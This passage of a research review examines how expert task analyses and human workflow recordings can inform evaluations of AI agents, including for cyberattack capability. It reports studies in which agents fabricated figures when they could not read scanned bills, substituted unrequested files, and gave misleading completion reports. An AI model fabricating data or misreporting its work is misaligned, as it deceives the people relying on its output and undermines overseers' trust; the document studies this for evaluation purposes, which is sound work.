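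They consulted 24 experts in three fields. Twelve genome researchers and four molecular biologists who crystallise proteins gave individual interviews, which followed a variant of applied cognitive task analysis. Eight curators who digitise biological collections had less time, so the researchers interviewed them as a group and watched the work. The work in each field fell into three steps, and the researchers scored each step as a separate task:

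| Field | Task | Score | Suggested use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein crystallisation | Choose the first experimental conditions | 30 | Augmentation |
| Protein crystallisation | Judge whether good crystals have formed | 24 | Augmentation |
| Protein crystallisation | Choose follow-up conditions | 35 | Collaboration |
| Genome annotation | Find the genes in a sequence | 35 | Collaboration |
| Genome annotation | Work out what the genes do | 35 | Collaboration |
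| Genome annotation | Check the quality of the results | 30 | Augmentation |
| Biological collections | Photograph specimens and labels | 16 | Automation |
| Biological collections | Transcribe the labels | 25 | Augmentation |
| Biological collections | Check the transcriptions | 29 | Augmentation |

The order is plausible. Photographing specimens is routine, whereas scientists choosing follow-up conditions for a crystal don't know which changes will improve it. But the researchers had no cut-off scores in advance. They saw three clusters in nine numbers and matched them to the three uses of AI.

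The scores also depended on who assigned them. Two researchers scored each task from the same interview material, and about 20% of their paired answers were opposites, such as yes and no. Another 15% differed by one level. They settled the opposites by discussion and averaged the rest. Turning interviews into a decomposition requires similar judgements, so two analysts may often disagree even if they have heard the same experts.

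No AI system attempted any of the nine tasks. The researchers largely set aside whether existing technology could do them, and they describe the criteria as a first step that still needs validation. The scores therefore indicate how an organisation might best use AI, not what AI can do. Ten of the 18 criteria concern workers' interests or an organisation's needs. One example is whether a task keeps employees' skills fresh, which would not matter to an attacker.

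Several of the remaining criteria rest on research into older kinds of automation. The researchers count complexity against automation partly because automated systems are "brittle", citing a 2009 handbook chapter, and they note that rule-based AI has difficulty with tacit knowledge. Current language models don't work from hand-written rules. An evaluator who borrowed these criteria could wrongly conclude that AI agents can't do complex work that relies on unwritten knowledge.

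The CSIRO researchers warn that the undemanding work CTA can miss may be well suited to automation, and their results fit this warning. The only task that scored low enough for full automation came from the one field where they watched people work. This may be a coincidence, since there were only three fields and digitising a collection is more routine than the other two jobs. An agent that exists only as software could not do even this task, because someone has to position each specimen for the camera.

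### From capability weights to a suitability score

Prunty and colleagues asked employees about their work without asking about AI. They argue that experts can say what their work requires but are poor at predicting what an unfamiliar AI system will do, and that the demands of work change much more slowly than AI models. One of their examples, building rapport with clients or colleagues, shows how the three stages of their method fit together.

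To profile the AI systems, the researchers listed 18 basic capabilities, such as planning, language and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe and want). For each capability, they wrote a scale of how much of it a test item demands, from 0 (none) to 5 (very high). On the theory of mind scale, solving a Sudoku alone is level 0, and recognising that someone cracking a coconut with a rock wants the food inside is level 1. The approach comes from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), in which language models annotated thousands of test items this way and people checked the annotations.

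Two language models rated the capabilities demanded by 19,535 items from 22 existing benchmarks. Their ratings for two capabilities hardly agreed, so the researchers dropped both. Items often demanded several of the remaining 16 at once, which made those capabilities hard to measure separately, so the researchers merged them into eight.

A statistical model then estimated each system's level on the eight capabilities from the items it passed and failed. A system's margin on a capability is its level minus the level the item demands, and a larger margin makes success more likely. When an item needs several capabilities, the smallest margin counts most. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a level of 4.25 for planning and 0.27 for object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. On an item that demands level 2 of both, its margins would be 2.25 and −1.73. Their plain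 average is 0.26, but the study's formula gives about −1.06. The statistical model adds a constant shared by all systems to this combined margin and converts the result into a probability of success.

GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 4.93 for language, 4.18 for social cognition and 0.03 for planning. It passed 48.7% of all items, while o4-mini, another OpenAI model, passed 61.8%.

Employees in six job domains filled in a questionnaire, and 410 responses remained after quality checks. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity, they chose five capabilities for an imaginary "robot helper" and divided 100 points among them. The researchers averaged the points, counting a capability as zero when someone had not chosen it. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and remembered skills received the most points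 for nearly every activity. For building rapport, employees put more weight than usual on social cognition and language.

**Combining the two.** The suitability score, on the study's logarithmic scale, is the weighted average of a system's capability levels:

log *S* = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ

Each *w* is a capability's share of the points. GPT-4o mini scored about 3.4 for building rapport. It scored higher than o4-mini because the activity draws on GPT-4o mini's strengths and planning has relatively little weight. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for every activity, with scores between about 4.1 and 4.6.

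Prunty and colleagues tested the profiling stage on 20 simulated agents whose true capabilities they knew. The estimated strengths and weaknesses correlated at 0.92 with the true ones. However, the statistical model used for the estimates had also generated the simulated answers, so the test shows only that the method works if its assumptions are correct. The researchers did not check whether a high suitability score predicts success at a real job, which an evaluator would need to know. They describe the scores as comparative and useful for choosing which tasks to pilot.

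The weights were fairly stable. Employees recruited through companies and people recruited online gave similar answers, with an average correlation of 0.80 across activities. For writing code, probably the activity closest to cyber operations, the correlation was only 0.23, and the estimate came from around 20 people.

### Why weights cannot replace a list of steps

*AI for Scientists* reports that CTA interviews about genome annotation and protein crystallisation produced a diagram of the workflow and an account of the challenges and the experts' strategies. Weights don't identify particular moments in the work, so an evaluator can't work out from them what to give an agent.

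The weights also don't record the order or number of steps in an activity. Suppose two activities give half their weight to language and half to planning, but one takes five steps and the other fifty. Any given system would get the same suitability score for both. If it had a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, it would complete the short activity 59% of the time and the long one about 0.5% of the time. The weights also omit which steps depend on others, where a retry is possible, and what equipment and access the work requires.

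Averaging can also hide a bottleneck. For an activity split equally between language and planning, GPT-4o mini would score a middling 2.48 despite having almost no measured planning ability. The formula has a setting that controls how far strengths make up for weaknesses, and one of the stricter values the researchers tried would reduce the score to about 0.7. They acknowledge that the analyst chooses this setting and cannot infer it from the data. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first for 17 of the 18 activities across the settings they tried, but a stable ranking doesn't show whether the best system is good enough to do the work.

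The employees' answers had little influence on which system scored highest. Most activities received similar weights, and the strongest systems led mainly in planning and mental control, which nearly every activity requires. Merging the capabilities also erased some distinctions employees had made. Planning and spatial navigation fell into the same group and received the same estimated level, so moving 20 points from one to the other would not change any system's score.

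Weights have an advantage over a list of steps because they don't require an AI agent to follow a human workflow. They may also apply to more than one threat. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that many "dangerous capabilities" are general abilities applied to a dangerous task, such as programming skill applied to malware development. A good measure of programming skill would therefore be useful for several threat models, but the evaluator would still need a description of each attack to identify the other obstacles.

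### How the weights could be wrong for an AI system

The employees rated only how important each capability was, but predicting success requires knowing how much of it a task demands. Language matters a great deal in customer service, for example, but most enquiries may need only ordinary fluency. Prunty and colleagues compare capability to a high jumper's best height, which predicts whether a jump will succeed only if you also know the height of the bar. The test items may also have been too easy to represent expert work, since very few reached level 4 on any of the eight merged capabilities and none reached level 5.

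Employees may also overlook abilities they use without thinking, as the surgeons did when they described an operation. The employees seldom chose object permanence, spatial reasoning or metacognition (judging one's own thinking), and the limit of five capabilities per activity made such omissions more likely. Object permanence was also the AI systems' weakest capability on average, so if a job depends on it and no employee gives it any points, the formula will overstate how suitable an AI system is for that job.

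The weights could also understate what AI can do. Human programmers rely heavily on planning and remembered procedures, but Prunty and colleagues suggest that AI systems often write code by statistical pattern matching. If so, a system could score badly on the abilities programmers chose and still produce working code. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's strategy as not genuinely competent because it differs from a human one. The opposite error, overstating what AI can do, is also possible. Burden points out that people who do well on Raven's matrices, a visual pattern puzzle, tend to be good at solving new problems in general, but in the 1990s computer programs that could do little else were beating most people at it.

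Tools complicate the comparison further. The study profiled models on their own, mostly with text questions, while an agent may have external memory, planning software and other aids. Prunty and colleagues note that a program tracking background events effectively gives an agent object permanence. An agent may therefore not share every weakness in its model's profile.

Prunty and colleagues propose rating workplace tasks on the same 0–5 scales as the test items, so that the ratings measure demand instead of importance and rely less on introspection. A written description of the task may not be enough to rate its demands accurately. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) found that, for coding agents, adding information about the existing code, the tests and the reference solution to the problem statement improved predictions of difficulty. Even accurate ratings would describe what the task demands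 of a person, not of an AI system. Prunty and colleagues conclude that the framework cannot solve this problem by itself, and that researchers will have to compare its scores with what happens when AI systems do the work.

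## The same office tasks done by people and by AI agents

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, October 2025) allows that kind of check for ordinary office work. The study recorded people and AI agents doing the same 16 tasks and compared the steps they took. The human workflows come from recordings of the mouse, keyboard and screen, not from CTA or people's descriptions of their work, so they include steps an expert might forget to mention but not the thinking behind them. If agents' steps differ from the ones people take, they will probably also differ from the ones people remember taking.

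The tasks cover five skills: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Examples include checking attendance records, matching invoices and designing a company web page. Most come from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company and uses programs to check the work at several points. Three freelancers with relevant experience attempted each task, producing 48 recordings. They could use any software, including AI. Four agents also attempted every task, producing another 64 recordings. Two were ChatGPT Agent and a commercial agent called Manus. The other two were versions of the open-source coding agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and one on Claude Sonnet 4.

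### From recordings to matched steps

A person's recording contained 5,831 actions on average, because the tool logged every keystroke. Merging consecutive keystrokes and scrolls reduced this to 981. An agent's recording had only 34 actions, since an agent can type a whole file in one action. The researchers could not see the exact actions of ChatGPT Agent and Manus, so they inferred them from the agents' on-screen commentary.

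Software split the work into steps by comparing each screenshot with the one before and making a cut wherever the picture changed sharply, for instance when someone switched from a browser to a code editor. This produced too many cuts, because zooming in on a page also changes the picture, so a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, merged neighbouring segments that seemed to belong together. It wrote a short sub-goal for each segment, then summarised groups of sub-goals into broader ones until one covered the whole task. The result resembles a hierarchical task analysis, except that it is built upwards from what happened on the screen.

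The same model then matched human steps to agent steps, and people corrected its matches. The researchers used the corrected matches to calculate the share of all steps in both workflows that had a match and the share of matched steps that came in the same order.

### Agreement at two levels of detail

At the top level, 83.0% of steps matched, and 99.8% of the matched steps were in the same order. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because many of these tasks allow little choice of order. For example, a worker has to open the file before charting the data.

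The 83.0% is the simple average of the study's figures for the five skills. The appendix gives 74.6% for all human-agent pairs and 83.5% for pairs of people. The human-agent figure rises to 84.4% when only agents that reached the end of the task and people who worked without AI are included. Some of that rise comes from excluding agents that stopped partway, since they have no later steps to match.

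| Skill | Human and agent steps matched | Agents' success rate | People's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 90.0% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Computation | 88.0% | 49.3% | 71.5% |
| Data analysis | 84.5% | 52.1% | 82.3% |
| Writing | 80.3% | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| Design | 72.1% | 60.6% | 91.7% |

Agents matched people's steps most closely in engineering, where they performed worst, and least closely in writing and design, where they performed best. Five skills with two to four tasks each are too few to establish a trend, but the results don't support the idea that an agent that follows the human steps is close to finishing the job. In engineering, the agents often got stuck configuring software, running scripts or starting a server, which a short list of steps might not mention.

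Agents and people agreed much less on the smaller steps inside each pair of matched steps. Agreement was 34.9% with people who wrote programs to do the work and 7.1% with people who didn't. The 34.9% is an average over the four agents, raised by OpenHands with GPT-4o, which scored 60.0% and had the lowest success rate. The other three scored between 20.0% and 30.0%.

It is hard to judge how low 7.1% is, because the study gives no figure at this level for pairs of people. Much of the gap may come from the choice of tool, since someone who cleans a table in Excel may share few small steps with a colleague who does it in Python. Either way, a decomposition into broad phases is more likely than a detailed one to fit an agent, but it gives the evaluator less idea of where the agent would fail.

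### How far to trust the labels

The researchers published the language model's instructions, which were looser than the main text suggests. When deciding whether to merge two segments, the model only had to check whether both screens showed the same software, so a long and varied stretch of work in one program could become a single step. The model also checked whether each step's actions fitted its label, and approved 95.6% of the agents' steps. But it had to approve any step whose actions attempted to make progress towards the goal, and any step with no recorded actions.

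A more serious problem, which Wang and colleagues report themselves, is that the labels often restated the user's instruction when the agent had done something else. In their example, the label described a script for extracting data from five receipts, but the agent had made up five entries and exported them. People and agents received the same instructions, so a label copied from the instruction would match the step of a person who had really done the work. Suppose a person and an agent each take five steps and four match, for an agreement of 80%. If one of those matches is false, the true figure is 60%. The study doesn't report how many labels had this fault, so readers can't correct the 83.0% figure for it.

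A 2026 study guarded against this by withholding the task description from the model that wrote the labels. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, analysed 30 desktop tasks done by eight sighted people, eight blind people and two versions of an agent. They described each recording at four levels: the clicks and keypresses, what each action did in the interface, the method, and the goal. For methods, the model had to choose from a fixed list of 14, such as "open" or "edit", so it could not describe the same behaviour in different words. The researchers then scored, from 0 to 100, how similar two recordings were in their recurring patterns:

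| Level of detail | Agent and sighted people | Sighted people with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and keypresses | 42.8 | 86.2 |
| Methods | 73.5 | 76.8 |
| Goals | 77.5 | 76.8 |

The main finding of the 2025 study therefore holds under a different procedure. However, part of the agreement at the higher levels arises because the labels omit details that distinguish the agents. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues trained a program to identify who had produced a recording. It recognised the agents 83.3% of the time from descriptions of what each action did, and 20.0% of the time from the methods alone. Dividing recordings into steps also remained difficult. When the model and a human annotator disagreed about methods, 93.4% of the errors the researchers inspected concerned where a step began or ended.

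The agent usually reached the same main goal as people but skipped many of their side goals, such as looking for help or closing extra windows. A list of requirements taken from the human recordings would therefore include some that the agent didn't need.

People and agents may work differently even when they use the same tool. In *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built tasks from recordings that developers had shared of their work in a terminal, a window for typing commands. The agents were told what result to produce but not how. Their commands overlapped with those in the human solution by a median of only 21.4%, although this understates the similarity where different commands do the same thing. Chu and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.20 between scores on these tasks and scores on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks experts write by hand. This is weak evidence because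 they compared only eight models, but it is a reason to doubt that expert-written tasks predict performance on work taken from recordings.

By contrast, *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined text-based programs on 84 tasks and found no consistent difference between human–agent similarity and human–human similarity. The agent's path was closer to people's paths on tasks where people took similar routes to one another. An evaluator could therefore record several experts before testing any agent. If the experts all take different routes, there is less reason to expect an agent to follow any one of them.

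### Programs in place of menus

The agents in the 2025 study wrote programs 93.8% of the time, which would be 60 of their 64 runs. In some of the other runs, the agent stalled while looking for files and never reached the main work. Agents wrote programs even for design. To make a company web page, one agent drew an image with Python code and another wrote HTML, while people browsed templates and moved elements around on a canvas. In one run, ChatGPT Agent tried the design tool Figma, but it spent many steps working out the interface and then went back to code.

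Newer models differ more in how they work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, reports that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, direct file changes and similar operations. Claude Opus 4.7 spent roughly 37% on these and roughly 37% on the graphical interface. The analysis covers only one run per model, but it suggests that a task decomposition could fit one model and not another.

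An evaluation that requires agents to work the way people do can badly underestimate them. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave agents only a terminal for 105 of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks. GPT-5.5 fully completed 25.7% of them, compared with 13.9% in the benchmark's official results. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly improved on its official score, going from 27.3% to 27.6%. But when the researchers told it to use each application's own controls and not change files directly, it completed only 15.5%. The ban also kept the agent from saving notes and building its own tools, so losing the ability to change files directly explains only part of the drop.

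Code is not always the better method, though. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared agents on 343 tasks suited to both the screen and the command line. Two agents that worked through the screen passed 75.2% and 73.0% of the tasks. An agent that used the command line passed fewer but took less than half as long. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) found that the advantage depended more on how each interface represents the work than on the type of application. Command-line agents did well at visual design, for example, although an evaluation designer relying on human experience would probably have guessed otherwise. They did well because many of the tasks involved pages, shapes and labels that a program can change directly.

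*OSWorld 2.0* dealt with unexpected routes in three ways. It scored the final state of the computer instead of a fixed sequence of steps. It ran several agents on each task before finalising it, which revealed solutions the task's writer might not have anticipated. Its analysis of why agents failed used a separate label, "untested", for runs in which an agent got around a particular difficulty or never reached it. Without that label, an evaluator could mistake avoiding a step for being able to do it, a problem that also arises when agents leave the planned route in cyber tests.

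They also tried expert elicitation by interviewing practitioners, which produced good tasks but was too expensive to use widely. About 90% of the final tasks came from trained annotators who had studied the work through tutorials, documentation and the software itself.

### Invented data and substitute files

One of the 2025 tasks required workers to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet, which people found trivial. An agent that couldn't read the bills made up plausible figures and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning the problem, even in its written reasoning. In another task, an agent had trouble extracting numbers from the company reports it was given, so it used copies it found on the web. Those reports were public, so the substitution may have only wasted time. If the files had been private, the agent could have analysed the wrong material.

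No accountant would list making up the total as a step in the task. A test that checked only for a completed spreadsheet would pass an agent that made up the total instead of reading the scanned bills, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the agent could read them. The risk of this mistake is greatest when a test scores written plans or reports. A test that requires access to an account would catch an invented password, because the password wouldn't work.

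More recent experiments help explain when agents invent data. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) made agents' tools fail in different ways. When a tool reported an error, agents invented a value at most 1.2% of the time. When it reported success but withheld the value for lack of permission, they invented one 30.2% to 46.5% of the time, depending on their instructions. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) similarly found that agents invented data more often after receiving partial or misleading data than after an outright refusal. Agents that retried the failed operation at least three times invented data in only 7.0% of cases.

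An agent may make up missing data even after a clear warning. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was combining the results of published studies. Its web tool returned a message that the numbers the agent needed were in images the tool could not read. The agent wrote code that filled in the missing values from assumptions, then presented precise-looking statistics based on them.

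Evaluators can't rely on agents' own reports to find such cases. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

A human workflow can still help an agent that lacks a good approach. When Wang and colleagues gave an agent a record of how people handled the bills, the agent read the bills one at a time and completed the task correctly. The same kind of help did not work for an agent that couldn't navigate a file directory. That agent finished its analysis only after a person fetched the files. These are single cases, but they suggest that an expert's list of steps may be more useful for guiding the agent under test than for scoring it.

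### Success, speed and people who delegate

People in the 2025 study had an average success rate of 84.6%, and the four agents' rates ranged from 34.5% to 53.0%, which is 31.6 to 50.1 percentage points lower. The main text gives the agents' rates as "32.5–49.5% lower", which roughly matches these gaps, but only if it means percentage points. The appendix uses the same range to compare the agents' success with how far they progressed through the task.

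These rates are now mostly out of date. In *OS-Omni* (2026), three leading models outperformed people on Linux tasks, but the best model results were 33.5 percentage points below people's on iOS and 25.6 below on macOS. Long tasks also remained difficult in mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on an older benchmark of short tasks, but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Lu and colleagues list a score of 31.4% for the newer Claude Opus 5.

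In 2025, agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed. At that rate, an agent could make about eight attempts in the time a person needs for one.

People used AI tools in about a quarter of the human recordings. Most used them for a particular step, such as getting ideas for a design. Unaided workers' steps matched each other's 84.0% of the time. The steps of people who used AI for part of a task matched those of unaided workers 76.8% of the time, and these people worked 24.3% faster. For people who let AI automate the whole task, the match was only 40.3%, and they were 17.7% slower. The automation figures seem to rest on only about three recordings. Wang and colleagues suspect that people with less expertise are more likely to hand over a whole task, which could account for some of the delay.

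The finding still matters for uplift tests, because a novice who relies on AI may work more like the people who handed the task to AI than like an unaided expert. Those people spent much of their time reviewing and debugging the AI's output, which an expert describing how to do the job alone would have no reason to mention.

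## Task analyses of people who find software vulnerabilities

Researchers have interviewed and watched people who look for security flaws for a living. These studies are the closest published equivalent to a CTA of a cyberattack, though all of the participants work lawfully and most of the studies aimed to improve tools or training.

### The same steps, different experience

For *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, Votipka (2020) interviewed ten software testers and fifteen "white-hat" hackers. The testers look for bugs of every kind before a product's release, while the hackers specialise in security vulnerabilities and report them, often for a reward. In interviews of 40 to 75 minutes, both groups described how they choose a program, search it and report what they find. In the dissertation's abstract, Votipka calls this a cognitive task analysis, although the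 questions followed a hierarchical task analysis, with extra ones about the tools and skills each step requires.

To Votipka's surprise, both groups described much the same process:

1. Collect background on the program and its earlier flaws.
2. Work out how the program operates.
3. Identify the parts that an outsider can influence.
4. Explore how the program responds to different inputs.
5. Recognise that one of the responses reveals a vulnerability.
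6. Report it.

People repeat the second, third and fourth phases until they find a vulnerability. Four hackers sometimes worked in the opposite direction, first spotting a likely weakness and then checking whether an outsider could reach it.

The hackers and testers differed mainly in the variety of their security experience. Hackers move between programs more often than testers, who may work on one company's products for years. All fifteen hackers read reports of vulnerabilities found in a range of programs, but only one tester did. Interviewees said that experience helped them choose what to try, notice less obvious ways into a program and recognise problems. One hacker spent a summer on a complex program and found nothing. After reading reports about similar programs, he went back and found a vulnerability in about a month.

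A list of process steps can therefore be accurate and still leave out what separates a capable person from an incapable one. A tester and a hacker would both recognise the six phases as their own work, but they might not find the same flaws. Similarly, completing each phase on an easy program shows little about how an agent would do on a hard one. The difficulty depends on the program, and the list doesn't help an evaluator choose one.

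The loop in the middle also allows retries. Ten independent passes, each with a 10% chance of finding a vulnerability, would find at least one 65% of the time. But more passes help only if something changes between them, and the hacker's lost summer suggests that repetition can't always make up for missing knowledge.

The evidence that experience makes the difference is weaker than the dissertation's summary implies, because Votipka did not measure anyone's skill. Hackers rated their own skill at 3.5 out of 5 on average, and testers rated theirs at 2.5. Yet three testers and only two hackers said they had found more than 500 vulnerabilities, and one tester who claimed no skill reported more than 100. These counts aren't a reliable measure of skill either, because some kinds of flaw are much easier to find than others. The testers were also working professionals, so the study can't show how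 a complete novice would proceed.

Agents may acquire a variety of examples differently from people. Hackers get some of theirs from published reports, and a language model has probably processed a great many of these in training. If reading is enough, an agent could start with a breadth of examples that takes a person years to build up. The interviewees doubted that reading was enough for people, because they thought books and courses only prepared someone for hands-on practice. Interviews with people can't show whether the same is true of a model.

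### Three phases or no fixed order

Reverse engineers work out what a program does without its source code, which is a large part of finding vulnerabilities and analysing malicious software. Votipka observed sixteen reverse engineers using a modified critical decision method. Each chose a program they had recently analysed and repeated the work on a shared screen while the interviewer asked about their decisions. The sessions averaged 70 minutes, although the original work had taken from several hours to weeks.

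*An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), an earlier paper on the same study, explains that the researchers chose this method because it had worked well in research on other experts. They built a three-phase model from the sessions. Reverse engineers first get an overview of the program, then scan the parts that look promising, and finally run small experiments to test specific guesses. They then return to scanning with better questions based on the results.

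Nyre-Yu, Butler and Bolstad, in *A Task Analysis of Static Binary Reverse Engineering for Security* (2022), argue that three-phase models of this kind summarise progress well in the abstract but hide how much people backtrack. They gave twelve experienced analysts from one company the same small program with a deliberate flaw, and asked them to think aloud while they looked for it. Four found it within the two-hour limit. The analysts moved constantly between seven mental states, such as setting a goal, forming a hypothesis and gathering information, and the researchers found no common order.

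Some of this disagreement probably comes from the methods. Votipka's participants described their searches from memory, and Nyre-Yu and colleagues point out that people have trouble recalling steps that produced nothing useful. Nyre-Yu and colleagues' own task may have hidden phases that exist in longer projects, because analysts need little overview of a small program that comes with a written description. They also barred their analysts from running the program, although eleven of the twelve said they would have liked to. Most of Votipka's participants did their experiments by running the program.

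Interviews with people who attack whole systems suggest that the order depends on the job. For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve security professionals, mostly penetration testers, whom clients hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. The interviewees described five types of assignment. The shortest takes one person two to four days, and the longest is red-teaming, in which three or four people covertly pursue a specific objective for a month or more.

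Testers of internal company networks described working in phases, starting with quiet methods and moving to ones that defenders would notice. But two of them said they could often obtain the highest level of access during the first phase. Web testers combined checklists with free exploration in no particular order. None of the twelve interviewees mentioned the Penetration Testing Execution Standard or MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue from which AI companies take many of their attack steps. The interviews were open-ended, so the testers may use these without having mentioned them. Even so, it would be risky to assume that such a catalogue describes how practitioners decide what to do next.

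*Job Analysis Results for Malicious-Code Reverse Engineers* (Cowley, 2014), a report for Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, describes stages in a career instead of phases in a task. Cowley first gathered 969 tasks, including duplicates, from six published sources on cybersecurity jobs, and found that none of the sources covered this role. She then interviewed all ten members of one team for about two hours each and identified five milestones, from learning the software to solving problems that no colleague can help with. The team estimated that it takes 8 to 12 months to become productive and five to seven years to reach a senior post. The report omits diagrams of how information moved through the team because their contents were proprietary.

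| Study | Participants | Method | How it divides the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votipka, interviews | 10 testers and 15 hackers | Hierarchical task analysis | Six phases, three of them in a loop |
| Votipka, observation | 16 reverse engineers | Modified critical decision method | Three phases, with results fed back |
| Nyre-Yu and colleagues | 12 analysts | Thinking aloud on a set task | Seven mental states in no common order |
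| Happe and Cito | 12 security professionals | Interviews | Different workflows for five types of assignment |
| Cowley | A team of 10 | Job interviews and demonstrations | Five milestones in a career |

In the two studies of reverse engineers and the hacker interviews, people form a guess about a program, test it and return to earlier work with what they have learned. Happe and Cito's testers also compare a system's behaviour with what they expected. The studies differ on whether this work has stages that an observer could reliably tell apart. An evaluator could reasonably use the stages to check that a set of tests covers the work, but has much less reason to score an agent on completing the stages in order.

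### Recognising a familiar problem

The observational study drew on Gary Klein and colleagues' theory of recognition-primed decision making, in which experienced people decide what to do by recognising that a situation is similar to one they have met before.

Votipka's results fit this account. Fourteen of the sixteen reverse engineers used earlier experience to decide where to look, and fifteen formed hypotheses by noticing similarities to things they had seen before. When nothing looked familiar, they used simple rules, such as starting with the largest part of the program. However, the study was not an independent test of the theory, because its interview method comes from the same research tradition and focuses on cues and past experience, so the interviews were likely to produce evidence of both.

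Happe and Cito's interviewees spoke of intuition, and one imagined "some organ that tingles if an operation looks fishy". When questioned further, the testers traced it to earlier assignments, hacking exercises and mistakes they had made as programmers. Happe and Cito warn that testers who rely on intuition may find flaws where they habitually look and miss many elsewhere. If so, even successful testers would give an evaluator an incomplete list of attack routes.

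Defenders rely on recognition too. Schaltegger, Ambuehl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Critical Role of Expert Intuition in Cyber Incident Response*, interviewed 23 people who investigate attacks on organisations. Intuition mattered most when they were deciding which alerts deserved attention and working out what had happened, the stages with the greatest uncertainty. Written guidance may be least helpful at these stages. Spring and Illari (2019), in *Review of Human Decision-making during Incident Analysis*, found a significant gap in the advice on how investigators should make decisions and evaluate evidence.

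Experts also find it hard to describe what they recognize. Cowley's team could list signs of an expert, such as excellent reports and detailed talks, but could not say exactly what expertise was or how to measure it. Many of their answers were identical. Cowley suspected groupthink, since some members had been discussing the same problems at social gatherings for months, although the team may have reached a sound consensus. Ten matching answers from one office could therefore be little more informative than one. An evaluator who wants several experts to fill the gaps in each other's accounts would do better to choose people who have never worked together.

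Seniority may be a poor way to choose experts for a task analysis. In the study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues, none of the four analysts with more than ten years' experience found the flaw, while four of the eight with less experience did. The sample was small, most of the analysts didn't know the software, and the study wasn't designed to compare performance. But a task decomposition based only on the most experienced analysts would have relied on the accounts of people who missed the flaw.

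Recordings also show mistakes that an expert might leave out of an interview. *Watching over the shoulder of a professional* examined 30 videos in which 11 hackers worked through practice challenges, and identified 124 distinct issues in how they worked, about four per video. The hackers had chosen to publish these videos. If even they go wrong this often, recovering from mistakes is a substantial part of the job, and an evaluation based only on a list of correct steps would not test it.

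### Limits that belong to the person or the contract

Some of what these studies describe exists only because people are doing the work. Votipka saw no reverse engineer read more than 50 lines of code from start to finish. Scanning for familiar features saves attention, so an agent that can read a whole program quickly might not need a scanning phase. Nearly a third of what Nyre-Yu and colleagues coded was information gathering, and about a quarter of that took place outside the analysis software. Analysts looked up standard functions, and eleven of the twelve reread their instructions. An agent may already have this information in its training or its working context.

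Other habits come from competition. Seven of the hackers Votipka interviewed preferred to do some things manually, or with tools that supported manual work, because they thought this gave them an advantage. One assumed that large companies had already run the automated tools. This preference makes sense for someone who is rewarded only for finding what others have missed, but an evaluator can't infer from it whether automated tools would work on a target that nobody has checked.

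Clients who hire security testers can remove steps that a criminal would have to complete. Happe and Cito report that clients often start an internal test by giving the tester access to a computer inside the network. Some also provide administrator rights or switch off antivirus software, because getting past it "takes time not skill". These shortcuts make good use of a week's paid work, but a task decomposition based on such a test would omit part of a real attack and so overstate an agent's chance of success.

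Because paid testers work to deadlines, a list of the attack routes they consider practical could understate what an agent might do. According to one tester, nobody hunts for previously unknown flaws during a test of a company's central user directory, because there isn't time. An agent that can search for weeks at low cost doesn't have the same reason to rule this out.

Happe and Cito interviewed only lawful hackers, but argue that criminals' activities are a subset of what red teams do. If that is right, red-team members would be good informants for an evaluation of cyberattacks. They cite only two documents in support, both about one ransomware group, Conti, so the claim is plausible for ransomware but largely untested for other kinds of crime.

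Most of the interviewees thought that skills carried over between capture-the-flag challenges and paid work, but specialists in areas such as industrial control systems, where a failure can cause physical damage, found the challenges introductory and shallow. An agent's success on these challenges may therefore be weaker evidence that it can attack a power plant than that it can attack a website.

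### Finding an expert and paying for the analysis

Researchers sometimes get little access to experts. For *Exploring Cognition and Proficiency in Cybersecurity Incident Response*, Schuster, Fausett and colleagues (2024) asked the security managers of a large networking company for one of their most proficient people, and interviewed that person for about three hours. They couldn't record audio for confidentiality reasons, so four people took notes and compared them afterwards. The researchers say that this is not a complete cognitive task analysis.

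The expert interviewed compared the job to a murder investigation, because the work begins after the damage and relies on incomplete evidence. A good investigator also has to judge which leads to abandon. That depends partly on whose computer is involved, so the finance director's laptop deserves more effort than an ordinary employee's. A test that supplied the evidence and required only an explanation would not measure this judgement. Because only one person was interviewed, we can't tell how much of this account describes the job in general and how much is specific to that person or their company.

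Schuster and colleagues say few analyses have been published because of scarce experts, secrecy and cost. They quote an estimate of $2,400 to $16,400 for a four-hour data collection session, depending on the methods and hourly rates. The estimate comes from a book about aviation, so it is only a rough guide to costs in cybersecurity. At those rates, one session with each of the three to five experts that Militello and colleagues recommend would cost $7,200 to $82,000. A large AI developer could afford that, but would probably find it harder to get the right people to talk.

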